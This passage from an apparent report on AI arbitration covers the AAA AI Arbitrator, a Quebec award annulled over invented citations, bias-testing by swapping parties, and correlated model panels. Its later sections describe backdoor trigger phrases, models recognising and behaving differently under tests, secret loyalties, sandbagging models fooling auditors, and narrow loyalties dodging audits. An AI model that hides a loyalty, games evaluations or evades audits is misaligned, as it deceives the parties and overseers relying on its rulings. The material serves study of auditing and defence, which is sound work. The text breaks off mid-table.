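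The association also told Akin Gump that it expected awards in 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75. That would cut the time by 40–50%, twice the reduction found in the tests. If everyone uses each deadline in full, without extensions, a case with no counterclaim lasts 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the feedback stage. Each side can request five more business days for each round of submissions. To get an award in 45 days, the parties would presumably have to file before their deadlines.

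The association does not state on its product page how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft, which would be the most useful number for a doubtful party. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know, in each case, whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. Even with that information, if humans changed only 2% of results, it could be hard to tell whether the drafts were excellent or the reviewers were approving them without proper scrutiny. The association could test this by planting errors in drafts of old cases, then publish the share that reviewers caught.

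The price may help explain the slow start. Suppose the subcontractor has an even chance of winning its $100,000, and the $2,500 it would pay for the AI is 40% less than the price of an ordinary arbitration. The ordinary price is then about $4,170, so the AI saves about $1,670. With an honest arbiter of either kind, the subcontractor would win $50,000 on average. It should therefore refuse the AI if it thinks the chance of a crooked ruling is more than 1,670 ÷ 50,000, or about 3.3 percentage points, higher than with a human.

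This leaves out lawyers' fees and the value of a quick result, which would both raise the figure. But the subcontractor's alternative is a human arbitrator whom it already trusts, at a modest price, so a little suspicion is enough to deter it from using the AI.

People may become less suspicious of AI as they get used to it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey of arbitration professionals conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found considerably more trust in AI among regular users. Some of them probably use it because they already trusted it.

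### What makes an award binding

If the builder loses and won't pay, the subcontractor has to go to court, because there is no escrow account. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes this fairly easy. Under the association's rules, the parties agree that a court may enter judgment on the award, and the Act then gives the winner a year to ask a court to confirm it. The court must confirm the award unless it finds one of a few specific faults. It then enforces the award like any other judgment, for instance by seizing money from the builder's bank account.

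The loser normally has only three months to ask the court to set the award aside, and has to show one of the following:

- someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or other improper means
- an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt
- an arbitrator refused to hear important evidence, or otherwise seriously mistreated a party
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or failed to make a definite award.

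An ordinary mistake of law is not on the list. The builder agreed to the AI in advance, so it could hardly argue that the arbitrator exceeded his powers just by using the AI.

A hidden bias in the model doesn't fit the listed grounds well. The act refers to partiality in the arbitrators, and the arbitrator here is a human who may have been fair. If the subcontractor had tampered with the model, the builder could allege fraud. If the bias came from the training data, the builder would probably struggle to find any ground. Three months is also a short time to discover a backdoor. So although the human signature makes an award easier to enforce, it may also make a biased award harder to challenge.

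The New York Convention of 1958 obliges courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with a short list of exceptions. A court may refuse if, for example, the procedure was not what the parties had agreed, or if enforcement would go against the country's public policy. Akin Gump warns that the losing party might challenge an AI-drafted award on public policy grounds, or argue that it was not "made by arbitrators", as the convention puts it. The human signature reduces the second risk but may not remove it.

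Parties who don't want a binding decision can agree at the start that the award will be advisory. Neither side can then cite it in any other proceedings, so a loser who distrusts the AI can ignore the result, and the winner would have to start again elsewhere.

### The Quebec award with invented authorities

On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The case did not involve the AI Arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the decision the first publicly reported one of its kind.

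A privately run care facility in Montreal claimed CAD 1,225,000 from the local health authority for services between 2019 and 2022. The authority replied that the facility had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard arguments for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim in August.

The facility and the association that represented it then looked up the authorities cited in the award. They could not find an article that Jeanniot attributed to a law professor. Three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award that he cited did not exist. These were the only authorities he cited for his legal analysis. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the remaining citations in the award only repeated what the parties had given him.

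The challengers first argued that the award violated public policy because the 90-day deadline undercut a three-year period guaranteed by law. The court rejected this, since even a real error of law would not justify annulment. Their second argument succeeded. The parties had chosen Jeanniot to decide their dispute, and the court held that an arbitrator may not hand that task to anyone else, including a computer program. He could use AI for help, as a judge uses a law clerk, but he had to do the reasoning himself.

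The court concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that he had delegated his decision. It accepted the false citations as sufficient evidence that he had used AI and did not require expert evidence. The citations were also central to his reasoning, so checking them might have changed his mind. The court ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days. It added that a reasoned award could stand despite minor use of AI, and that not every false citation would invalidate an award.

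Jeanniot later told Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication, that he had decided the case and drafted the award himself. He said he then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and didn't check them. If this is true, the AI decided nothing, and the court mistook his carelessness for delegation.

The opposite mistake is more worrying, because an arbitrator who let an AI decide the whole case and then checked the citations would leave a court very little evidence of it. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect this if the award contained no invented citations. Detection will get harder as models invent fewer citations.

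Some losing parties will still try to overturn an award over the use of AI. According to Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*, the petitioner in *LaPaglia v. Valve* asked a federal court in California to set aside an award partly because the arbitrator had allegedly used AI to draft it.

The Quebec judgment also does not settle what happens when the parties have agreed to an AI. In the view of Arbitration Matters, they would have very little room to challenge the award, because the court based its reasoning on respect for the procedure the parties had chosen.

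Parties who use the AI Arbitrator choose a procedure in which a human arbitrator reviews the draft. If the arbitrator signed without reading the draft, the losing party could complain that the agreed procedure wasn't followed, but it would have trouble proving this. It never sees the draft, and the rules forbid it to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. It can ask for copies of the case documents, except those the association considers privileged or confidential.

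### Awards without a human arbitrator

Arbitrus.ai, a commercial rival, proposes arbitration without a human arbitrator. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't define an arbitrator or require one to be human, so parties who knowingly chose software would have a reasonable argument for enforcing its award in the United States. Their argument would be much weaker in France, where, as Mayer Brown points out, the law allows only a natural person to exercise an arbitrator's mandate.

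Removing the human would let a suspicious party test the whole decision-maker by testing the software, whereas with the AI Arbitrator its tests would cover only the drafts. But no one could then stop a backdoor in the software from taking effect.

Forethought's 2026 sketch of AI adjudication proposes other checks in place of the human signature. The parties put money in escrow when they sign a contract. If they have a dispute, an AI decides who is right and the remedy follows automatically, so the winner doesn't need a court. Auditors examine a sample of the rulings, and a party unhappy with its ruling can pay to appeal.

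Auditing a sample takes much less effort than having a human review every ruling, and it works well against an arbiter that cheats often. The table shows the chance that a captured arbiter escapes detection if auditors pick cases at random and recognise every corrupt ruling they see.

| Crooked rulings | Chance of escape if auditors check 5% of cases | Chance of escape if auditors check 20% of cases |
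| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 50 | 8% | about 0.001% |

Sampling would almost certainly catch an arbiter that favoured builders in 50 small disputes, but it would probably miss one that cheated only in a single high-stakes dispute. It therefore suits a steady stream of ordinary contract disputes much better than a conflict between two governments, which may need only one ruling.

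Appeals protect a party in a single large case, since the loser can demand a review of the ruling against it. The fee discourages hopeless appeals without stopping serious ones. If an appeal over $100,000 costs $5,000, refunded if the appeal succeeds, the loser should appeal whenever its chance of winning is above about 5%. But the appeal has to go to someone other than a copy of the same model.

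Automatic payment also makes a mistaken ruling more harmful. The builder in the earlier example keeps its money until a court orders it to pay, so it has time to look for a reason to object. Under Forethought's design, the money could be gone before anyone had audited the ruling, unless the escrow holder waited for the appeal. This may be why Forethought is cautious about its proposal and concedes that nobody can yet provide the neutrality the proposal needs.

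### How far a human signature answers an adversary's doubts

The American Arbitration Association had good reason to call the human's role central in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* in June 2026. It argued there that a faster process is no improvement if the parties don't trust it. The value of the human reviewer's signature to an adversary depends on how often the reviewer would catch a rigged draft.

Suppose a party thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side has captured the software, and will tolerate up to a 20% chance of a crooked ruling. A reviewer who catches half of all crooked drafts brings the risk down to 15%, so the party should accept. But the reviewer can rewrite the whole award, so the other side could also get its way by capturing the reviewer. If there is a 5% chance of that, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 19%, which is just low enough that the party should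 still accept.

The assumption that the reviewer catches half is generous. In close cases, where a fair arbitrator could decide either way, a captured model could rule for the side it favours every time, with sound reasoning and real citations. The reviewer would have no reason to object.

He also has limited time. Even if he received the whole $2,500, at $500 an hour it would pay for only five hours' work.

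The check would be stronger if the human read the submissions and wrote down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's. If the two decisions differed, a second human could take over. The association's rules don't require this, and it would use up much of the saving.

Commercial parties can accept a weaker check because they have many other protections. A court that both must obey can make the loser pay and can set aside a corrupt award. The American Arbitration Association handles many cases and would lose customers if people learned that it favoured one side. The cases will also tend to be small and straightforward, according to *The AI Arbitrator*, a commentary on the association's website. It would make no sense to plant a backdoor in one of OpenAI's models to win a $100,000 building dispute.

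A hostile government with a border or a weapons programme at stake might have very good reason to distrust an arrangement like the American Arbitration Association's. No court stands above both governments with the power to seize what the loser owes. An American association using an American company's models may be neutral between two American builders, but Iran would not think it neutral between Iran and the United States. A government can also threaten a human reviewer, or the reviewer's family, in ways that a building company can't.

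In one respect, though, hostile states have more to gain. If two governments can't agree on any human arbitrator, their only alternative may be a damaging conflict, so they could reasonably accept a risk of capture that would lead the subcontractor to choose ordinary arbitration instead.

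## Testing an AI judge for favouritism

Each party can test an AI arbiter for bias before agreeing to use it. The simplest test is to give the arbiter the same dispute twice, with the parties' names swapped the second time.

### Swapping the parties

An auditor can test an arbiter for favouritism by giving it two versions of a dispute in which a warship has fired on a fishing boat in contested waters. In the first, the boat belongs to country A and the warship to country B. In the second, the auditor swaps the countries' names but keeps the weather, warnings and witness statements the same. An arbiter that rules on the facts would favour the boat's owner in both versions or in neither, so if country A wins both times, the ruling depended on the name.

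The table gives made-up results for 400 disputes, each heard twice.

| Result of the two hearings | Disputes |
| --- | --- |
| The same side of the facts wins under either name | 368 |
| Country A wins both | 24 |
| Country B wins both | 8 |

Country A won 368 + 2 × 24 = 416 of the 800 hearings, or 52%. Models sometimes answer an identical question differently, so some of the 32 changed rulings may be noise. But noise alone should give each country about 16 of them, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) of √32 ÷ 2, or about 2.8. Country A's 24 is nearly three standard errors above 16, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

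The auditor can also swap the language of the file, the order in which the parties plead, and the AI model that drafted each side's pleadings. Including the name swap, there are four swaps and so 16 versions of each dispute, which means 400 disputes need 6,400 hearings. Testing every combination lets the auditor work out which changes affected the ruling.

Deleting the parties' nationalities from the file is not enough to hide them, because a surname or a city can reveal them. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) rewrites a standard bias test by replacing labels such as "an Italian" with names typical of the country. An auditor could make the same substitution to test whether an anonymised file still reveals nationality.

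### How many rulings an audit needs

Sometimes an auditor has only a record of who won. If the parties were assigned their sides at random in n independent cases, a neutral judge should rule for each party half the time, with a standard error of 0.5/√n.

| Cases (n) | Standard error | Tilt equal to two standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
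| 2,500 | 1 point | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1 point |

If bias raises one party's win rate by two percentage points, from 50% to 52%, the difference reaches two standard errors only at 2,500 cases. With that many cases, an auditor who flags bias at two standard errors will still miss it about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. Detecting the bias four times in five takes about 5,000 cases.

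The swap test needed only 800 hearings to find the same tilt, because it compares hearings of the same dispute. With 800 unrelated cases, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, so a result of 52% could easily be luck.

Two states that brought ten disputes a year would need 250 years to reach 2,500, but adversaries rarely need that much precision. The party in the first row of the acceptance table would get 0.4 of the stake by fighting, so it could accept winning anything above 40% of the time. A hundred cases give a good chance of detecting a tilt much bigger than that. A small, steady bias matters far more to a company with thousands of claims.

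### National bias in models

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran a large swap test on seven models from the United States, Europe and China. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios involving war crimes, genocide and other violations, each with blanks for the aggressor and the target. They filled the blanks with 32 pairs of countries. Eight pairs had fought recently (Russia and Ukraine, for example), eight had political tensions (China and the United States), eight had no recent quarrel (France and Germany) and eight were fictional.

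The models had to classify the act under the law, rate its severity and argue for each side. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers to each swapped pair. It scored each pair from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of unequal treatment, such as loaded wording or a different assignment of responsibility, for a maximum of 15.

The fictional countries are a useful control because a model has no political bias for or against them. If its answers change when Barataria becomes the aggressor, the cause is inconsistency rather than politics. Every model was less even-handed with the rival countries than with the fictional and uncontested ones. The average gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Some models refused the task or rejected the scenario as false for only one of the two countries, which in an arbitration would leave one party without a hearing.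 For these models, this accounted for much of the difference.

The scores measure how unequal the analysis was, and a gap of half a point might never change who wins. The models also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which an arbiter would normally use. But the result doesn't seem to come from bias in the scoring model, because Abboud and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they repeated the scoring with a second model and with the country names hidden.

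Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, instead collected 109 real historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. They wrote a neutral description of each event, with two opposing national views. Four models, all now superseded, had to choose one view, accept both or reject both. These were their answers when asked three times about each of the 14 events between the United States and China.

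| Model | Country of origin | Chose the US view | Chose the Chinese view | Accepted or rejected both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 29% | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 31% | 21% | 48% |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71% | 14% | 14% |

Asking the models to be unbiased made little difference, and GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American view rose slightly, to 83%. When Salnikov and colleagues attached each view to the wrong country, GPT-4o-mini no longer showed a clear preference and rejected both views 43% of the time. They suspect the swap confused the models. A model trained on the real history can detect such changes, which is a good reason to audit with invented disputes.

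### Language, order and authorship

*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages who deserved credit for 21 contested inventions. The models named the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov in 85% of answers in Russian, but in only about half of answers in other languages. They named Bell and the Wright brothers almost every time in every language.

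English may be a poor choice as a neutral language for arbitration, since the model might take the weaker claimant's case into account less often. Letting each side plead in its own language wouldn't remove the problem. A safer method is to translate the whole case file into both sides' languages, have the model decide the case in each, and compare the rulings.

The order of the evidence can also affect an AI judge's decision. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two OpenAI models simplified criminal cases and varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments and had a weaker effect on GPT-5.2's. Careful prompting didn't reliably remove the effect. Asking GPT-4o for an interim view of guilt also influenced its final decision, so an audit should take the model through the same stages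 as a real case.

In a separate test of nine models, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that all of them still leaned towards the first of two answers after being told not to. The parties can deal with this by having the arbiter hear every real case in both orders. If the two rulings differ, the case is probably close enough to deserve a human's attention.

Earlier studies that Guey and colleagues cite also found that models tend to prefer their own writing. A party could exploit this by using the arbiter's model to draft its pleadings. The other side could do the same, or the parties could agree to have one program rewrite all pleadings in the same style.

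### Agreeing on what counts as fair

The 81% figure for GPT-4o-mini looks like bias, but the American view may have been better supported in most of those 14 events. We can't tell from the figure, because there is no agreed list of which side was right.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) has models pick the more uncooperative country and compares their picks with a baseline meant to represent an unbiased choice. In six of the eight UN Security Council functions it covers, every model picked China more often than the baseline implied. A Chinese diplomat could call this proof of bias, but more tests of the same kind would not settle the matter, because an American could reply that the baseline is wrong and China is less cooperative.

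A swap test checks whether a model gives the same ruling on the same facts when the parties' names are swapped, so nobody has to decide who deserves to win. But a model can pass this test and still apply a rule that always helps one side. For example, a rule might let an upstream state build any dam that its neighbour can't prove harmful. A model that applied this rule equally to India and Pakistan would pass every swap test, but the rule would always favour India, because only India is upstream on the rivers they share. Training data can have the same effect, since a model trained on arbitration awards that were generous to foreign investors would favour the investor whatever the parties were called.

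Equal win rates are weak evidence that a judge is impartial. Suppose A and B each bring 100 claims, and 70 of A's deserve to succeed but only 30 of B's. A judge that grants 50 of each side's claims has wrongly rejected at least 20 of A's and wrongly allowed at least 20 of B's.

The parties also have to decide whether an arbiter should ever look beyond the rules. In the war-crimes experiment described earlier, sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) describe trying to make the model behave more like the judges, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy or predict how a panel of judges would rule. It still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant.

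The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports another experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a complicated case. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none. Posner sees this rigidity as a possible weakness, because law students behave in much the same way. Adversaries may prefer it, because each can predict how the arbiter will apply a rule and neither has to worry that the other will arouse more sympathy. But they then need to bargain much harder over the rules themselves.

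Before testing, the parties should write down which differences must never affect a ruling and how much favouritism they will tolerate. Past conduct will probably be the hardest to agree on. If one state has broken three earlier treaties, its rival will think the arbiter should doubt its word, and the state itself will call that prejudice. A test that swaps the two states' names also swaps their reputations, so an auditor can't interpret a changed ruling until the parties have agreed whether past conduct may count.

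### What an audit can miss

If swapping the parties in 3,000 disputes changes no rulings, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed rulings is below one in 1,000. But this holds only for disputes like those in the test. An arbiter controlled by one side could rule fairly in disputes over fishing boats and favour that side only in disputes over borders.

A backdoor can be even harder to find. Suppose the captor can trigger it just by including a certain sequence of four words in its pleadings. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10 million billion possible sequences, and a million random attempts would have about a one in ten billion chance of including the right one.

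Even a swap test on those pleadings could miss the trigger phrase. The auditor exchanges the parties' names but leaves the phrase where it was, so the same side of the case wins both times and the ruling seems to follow the facts. If a neutral program reworded both sides' pleadings, that would remove a trigger that depended on exact words, but it might not remove one that depended on a fact, such as a particular date.

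Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and act differently in real use. Monitoring the model in use may not catch this either. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

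Auditors can't rely on a model's output to reveal whether it suspects it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in its output in only 2.3% of interactions.

Recognising a test does no harm if the model would rule the same way regardless, but much less is known about whether it would. A LessWrong post, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), examines Anthropic's tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Signals inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. But Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

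The parties could also make the real case look like a test by hiding it among 99 invented disputes and using fictional country names in all 100. A captured arbiter that couldn't identify the real case would have to cheat in many of them and risk exposure, or cheat in one at random with a 1% chance of choosing correctly. This might work for an obscure contract, but it would be much harder with a famous border dispute, whose geography any model would recognise, or if the captor could mark the real file with a trigger.

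### Secret cases and live reruns

A developer that knew the test cases in advance could train the model to be fair in only those cases, so each side should write half of them in secret. Neither side gains by writing disputes that favour it, because the arbiter judges each dispute twice, with the two sides' names swapped the second time.

A party looking for an excuse to withdraw could still run hundreds of tests and publish only the worst. If the threshold for failure is two standard errors, a neutral arbiter will fail about one test in twenty by chance. To prevent this selective reporting, both sides should agree on the pass mark before the audit begins, and each can give the other a digital fingerprint of its cases so that neither can add or drop any later. The cases have to stay secret until the audit is over, and each new version of the model needs fresh ones.

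Auditors can keep testing the arbiter after it starts work. After each real ruling, they can give a fresh copy of the model the same file with the names swapped. This tests the one dispute the parties actually care about. If the ruling changes, the escrow holder can delay payment until after an appeal.

The method suits a dispute over a delivery or a missile count, where either party could have been on either side. It works poorly for the Beagle Channel dispute, because swapping Argentina and Chile would produce a map that any model could identify as false. In such cases, auditors could rerun the case in another language or with the pleadings in the opposite order, which leaves the facts intact but tests for fewer kinds of favouritism.

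### A panel of three models

Another safeguard is to let each party choose one model and have a third break ties, much like a chamber of the Iran–United States tribunal. If each model had a 10% chance of a wrong ruling and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time.

But the models tend to make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same public text, often with similar methods. Kohli measured this with nine models from seven developers. Each model judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of the nine should have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%.

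Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. With the same φ, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 votes, and a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6.

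A simple model gives an estimate of the effect on three arbiters. Suppose all three give the same answer for shared reasons in 39.1% of cases, and otherwise err independently. The panel is then wrong 0.391 × 10% + 0.609 × 2.8% = 5.6% of the time. That is better than one model's 10%, but twice the 2.8% the parties might have expected if they assumed all errors were independent.

Choosing models from rival developers helps less than expected because the models can still make similar errors. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

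Other panels were also worth far fewer votes than they had judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. Choosing judges from different developers did reduce the correlation in that study, from 0.53 to 0.34. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 votes. Two of the judges it examined differed only in the random numbers that started their training, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Training three copies of a model separately would therefore not make them independent.

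These tasks are much simpler than arbitration, and the models are no longer the newest. For adversaries, the direction of the shared errors matters more than their number. Random mistakes hurt both sides equally, but voting among models would not remove a shared bias towards one country. In the experiment by Salnikov and colleagues, the Chinese model chose the American view more often than the Chinese one, and the Russian model took the American side against the Soviet Union 64% of the time. A government that appointed a model from its own country might therefore get less protection than it expected.

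A party could easily get a loyal vote by instructing its model to take its side. When Salnikov and colleagues told the same four models to answer as a Chinese patriot, the models chose the Chinese view between 93% and 100% of the time. If both parties gave their own models instructions like that, the two votes would cancel out and the third model would decide the outcome. The parties would need to see every instruction each model received, and to test the tie-breaker as thoroughly as they would test a sole arbiter.

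A panel may be most useful for flagging doubtful rulings. Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% when they disagreed, so the parties could send any split ruling to human arbitrators. Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong, compared with the one in 5,000 expected if the models had erred independently.

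## Searching a model's weights for a hidden loyalty

An audit of rulings can miss a bias that appears only in disputes the auditors never test. A party that has the model's weights can also run the model, record its activations and search them for signs of a hidden aim. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes for every word it processes, and they encode things like the subject of the text and what is likely to come next.

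### Whose interest a hidden aim might serve

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls a model secretly loyal if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to users or auditors. That actor could be a state, a company or an executive at an AI company.

Two states in a dispute will each first suspect the other of planting a hidden loyalty in the model, but the developer could also have planted one, to itself or to its own government. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one leading model in public use systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Whether or not anyone intended this, people who had quarrelled with that person would not want the model as an arbiter.

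A model can also pick up an unintended aim in training. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes these aims from planted loyalties. An accidental aim is less likely to favour the other side. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a malicious developer can train a model directly to fool its inspectors, which may make it harder to detect than one that went wrong by accident.

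### An auditing game with a planted aim

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted a hidden aim in a model and had four teams of people look for it (Marks et al., *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). During training, programs called reward models score a model's answers so that it learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Reward models can give high scores to the wrong answers, and the hidden aim was to exploit these errors.

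*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired this aim. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. These ranged from harmless ones, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, like an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. They held back the other five, which let them check whether the model had learned a general aim or only 47 separate habits.

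To win, a team had to find the one aim behind all the model's odd behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did. Their methods included probing the model's behaviour, searching its training data and reading its internal features.

Asking the model directly about its aim was of little use, but indirect methods sometimes worked. When researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the results revealed something about the reward models. When they had it continue a description of an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% did.

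Those figures come from a follow-up, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. After the researchers trained the model not to confess, both indirect methods failed almost completely. But one internal feature became active whenever the model acted on one of the invented preferences, for example by quoting a country's population or recommending a film for no reason. The same feature was active when the model read about the Oxford study. It also responded to chemistry, so an inspector who found it might not have understood what it meant.

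### How inspectors read activations

Inspectors often use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks an activation into a small number of features. Each feature tends to activate for a recognisable subject, such as chocolate or AI regulation, and researchers identify the subject by reading the passages that activate the feature most.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in ordinary English. One modified copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training improves both copies until the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which is only possible if the text contains much of the same information.

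The descriptions can be wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods. Bazzani and Mossing have since reduced the number of false claims and extended the tool to draw on several layers of the model at once (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). They also found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

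The tool could help show whether the arbiter recognised the tests, which testing alone leaves open. Anthropic found signs that a Claude model knew it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A party could run the same check on its own invented disputes and give less weight to those the arbiter seemed to recognise. The percentages are useful only for comparison, since no one can directly measure whether a model believes it is being tested.

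### Success with and without the training data

AI agents can now play the auditor, and unlike people, they can repeat the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the aim in the Marks game 13% of the time. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it 42% of the time. The most useful tools were for reading activations and searching the training data.

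These successes depended heavily on the training data. A sparse autoencoder helped if its makers had trained it on the same documents as the target, and failed if they had left out the ones about the Oxford study. Without access to that data, later agents won less than 3% of the time using the older tools, and 12–15% of the time using natural language autoencoders. (These agents ran on a different model, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier 13%.)

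Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more data did not always help. Agents with only the documents from the first stage of training did better than agents with the full set, which assumed the problem lay in the later stages and mostly searched there. Agents with less data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of which is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigates each model, then makes ten guesses about what is wrong, and succeeds if any is right.

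| What the auditor could use | Needs the weights? | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | No | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |
| Best earlier tool for reading or changing activations | Yes | 44% |
| Having the model continue many half-written documents | No | 58.0% |
| An introspection adapter | Yes | 59% |

The 44% and 59% figures come from *Introspection Adapters*, by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026). Their adapter is a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own learned habits. They trained it on hundreds of models in which they had planted known habits. The next-best tool in their comparison scored 53%, so the adapter's lead may be anywhere from one to six percentage points.

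On average, then, a party that can examine the weights does barely better on this test than one that questions the model cleverly. *Pando* (2026) identified when the weights matter more by training simple decision rules into models and varying whether the models explained their decisions truthfully. When the explanations were true, questioning worked at least as well as any method that used the weights. When they were false or missing, methods that traced which parts of the input had affected the answer did better. The second case applies to a captured arbiter, because it would give false reasons for its rulings.

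The introspection adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours in the replicated game model, up from two without it, but never the aim behind them. Knowing the behaviours might be enough to vet an arbiter, because a party that learns that the model favours Russia in policy discussions can reject it without knowing why.

### Why a clean search may prove little

The success rates depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. In AuditBench, auditors' success rate across all tools averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested this by training the same habits into models in seven ways. The habits were equally strong in every version, but one tool for reading activations found them much more easily in some versions than in others.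 A tool that works on practice models may therefore fail on the real arbiter.

A narrow loyalty is especially hard to find by questioning. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in rare circumstances. Five fixed questioning techniques found nothing until the auditors knew who the politician was, and even then none succeeded more than 17% of the time. Adversaries have an advantage because each already suspects the other of being the beneficiary. But if the model is loyal to its developer or an outsider, both will ask about the wrong one.

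Searches can also lead auditors to accuse an honest model. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one model correctly and accused all three honest ones. They got two right after another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Auditors do much better when the model isn't trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both honest models.

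To see what these rates are worth to a party, suppose it starts with q = 0.3 and will accept the arbiter if q falls to 0.2. If d is the chance that a search would find a real loyalty, and the search never accuses an honest model, then a search that finds nothing lowers q to

0.3(1 − d) / (0.3(1 − d) + 0.7)

| Chance of finding a real loyalty (d) | Where such a rate occurred | q after a clean search |
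| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Fixed questions about a narrow loyalty, beneficiary unknown | 0.30 |
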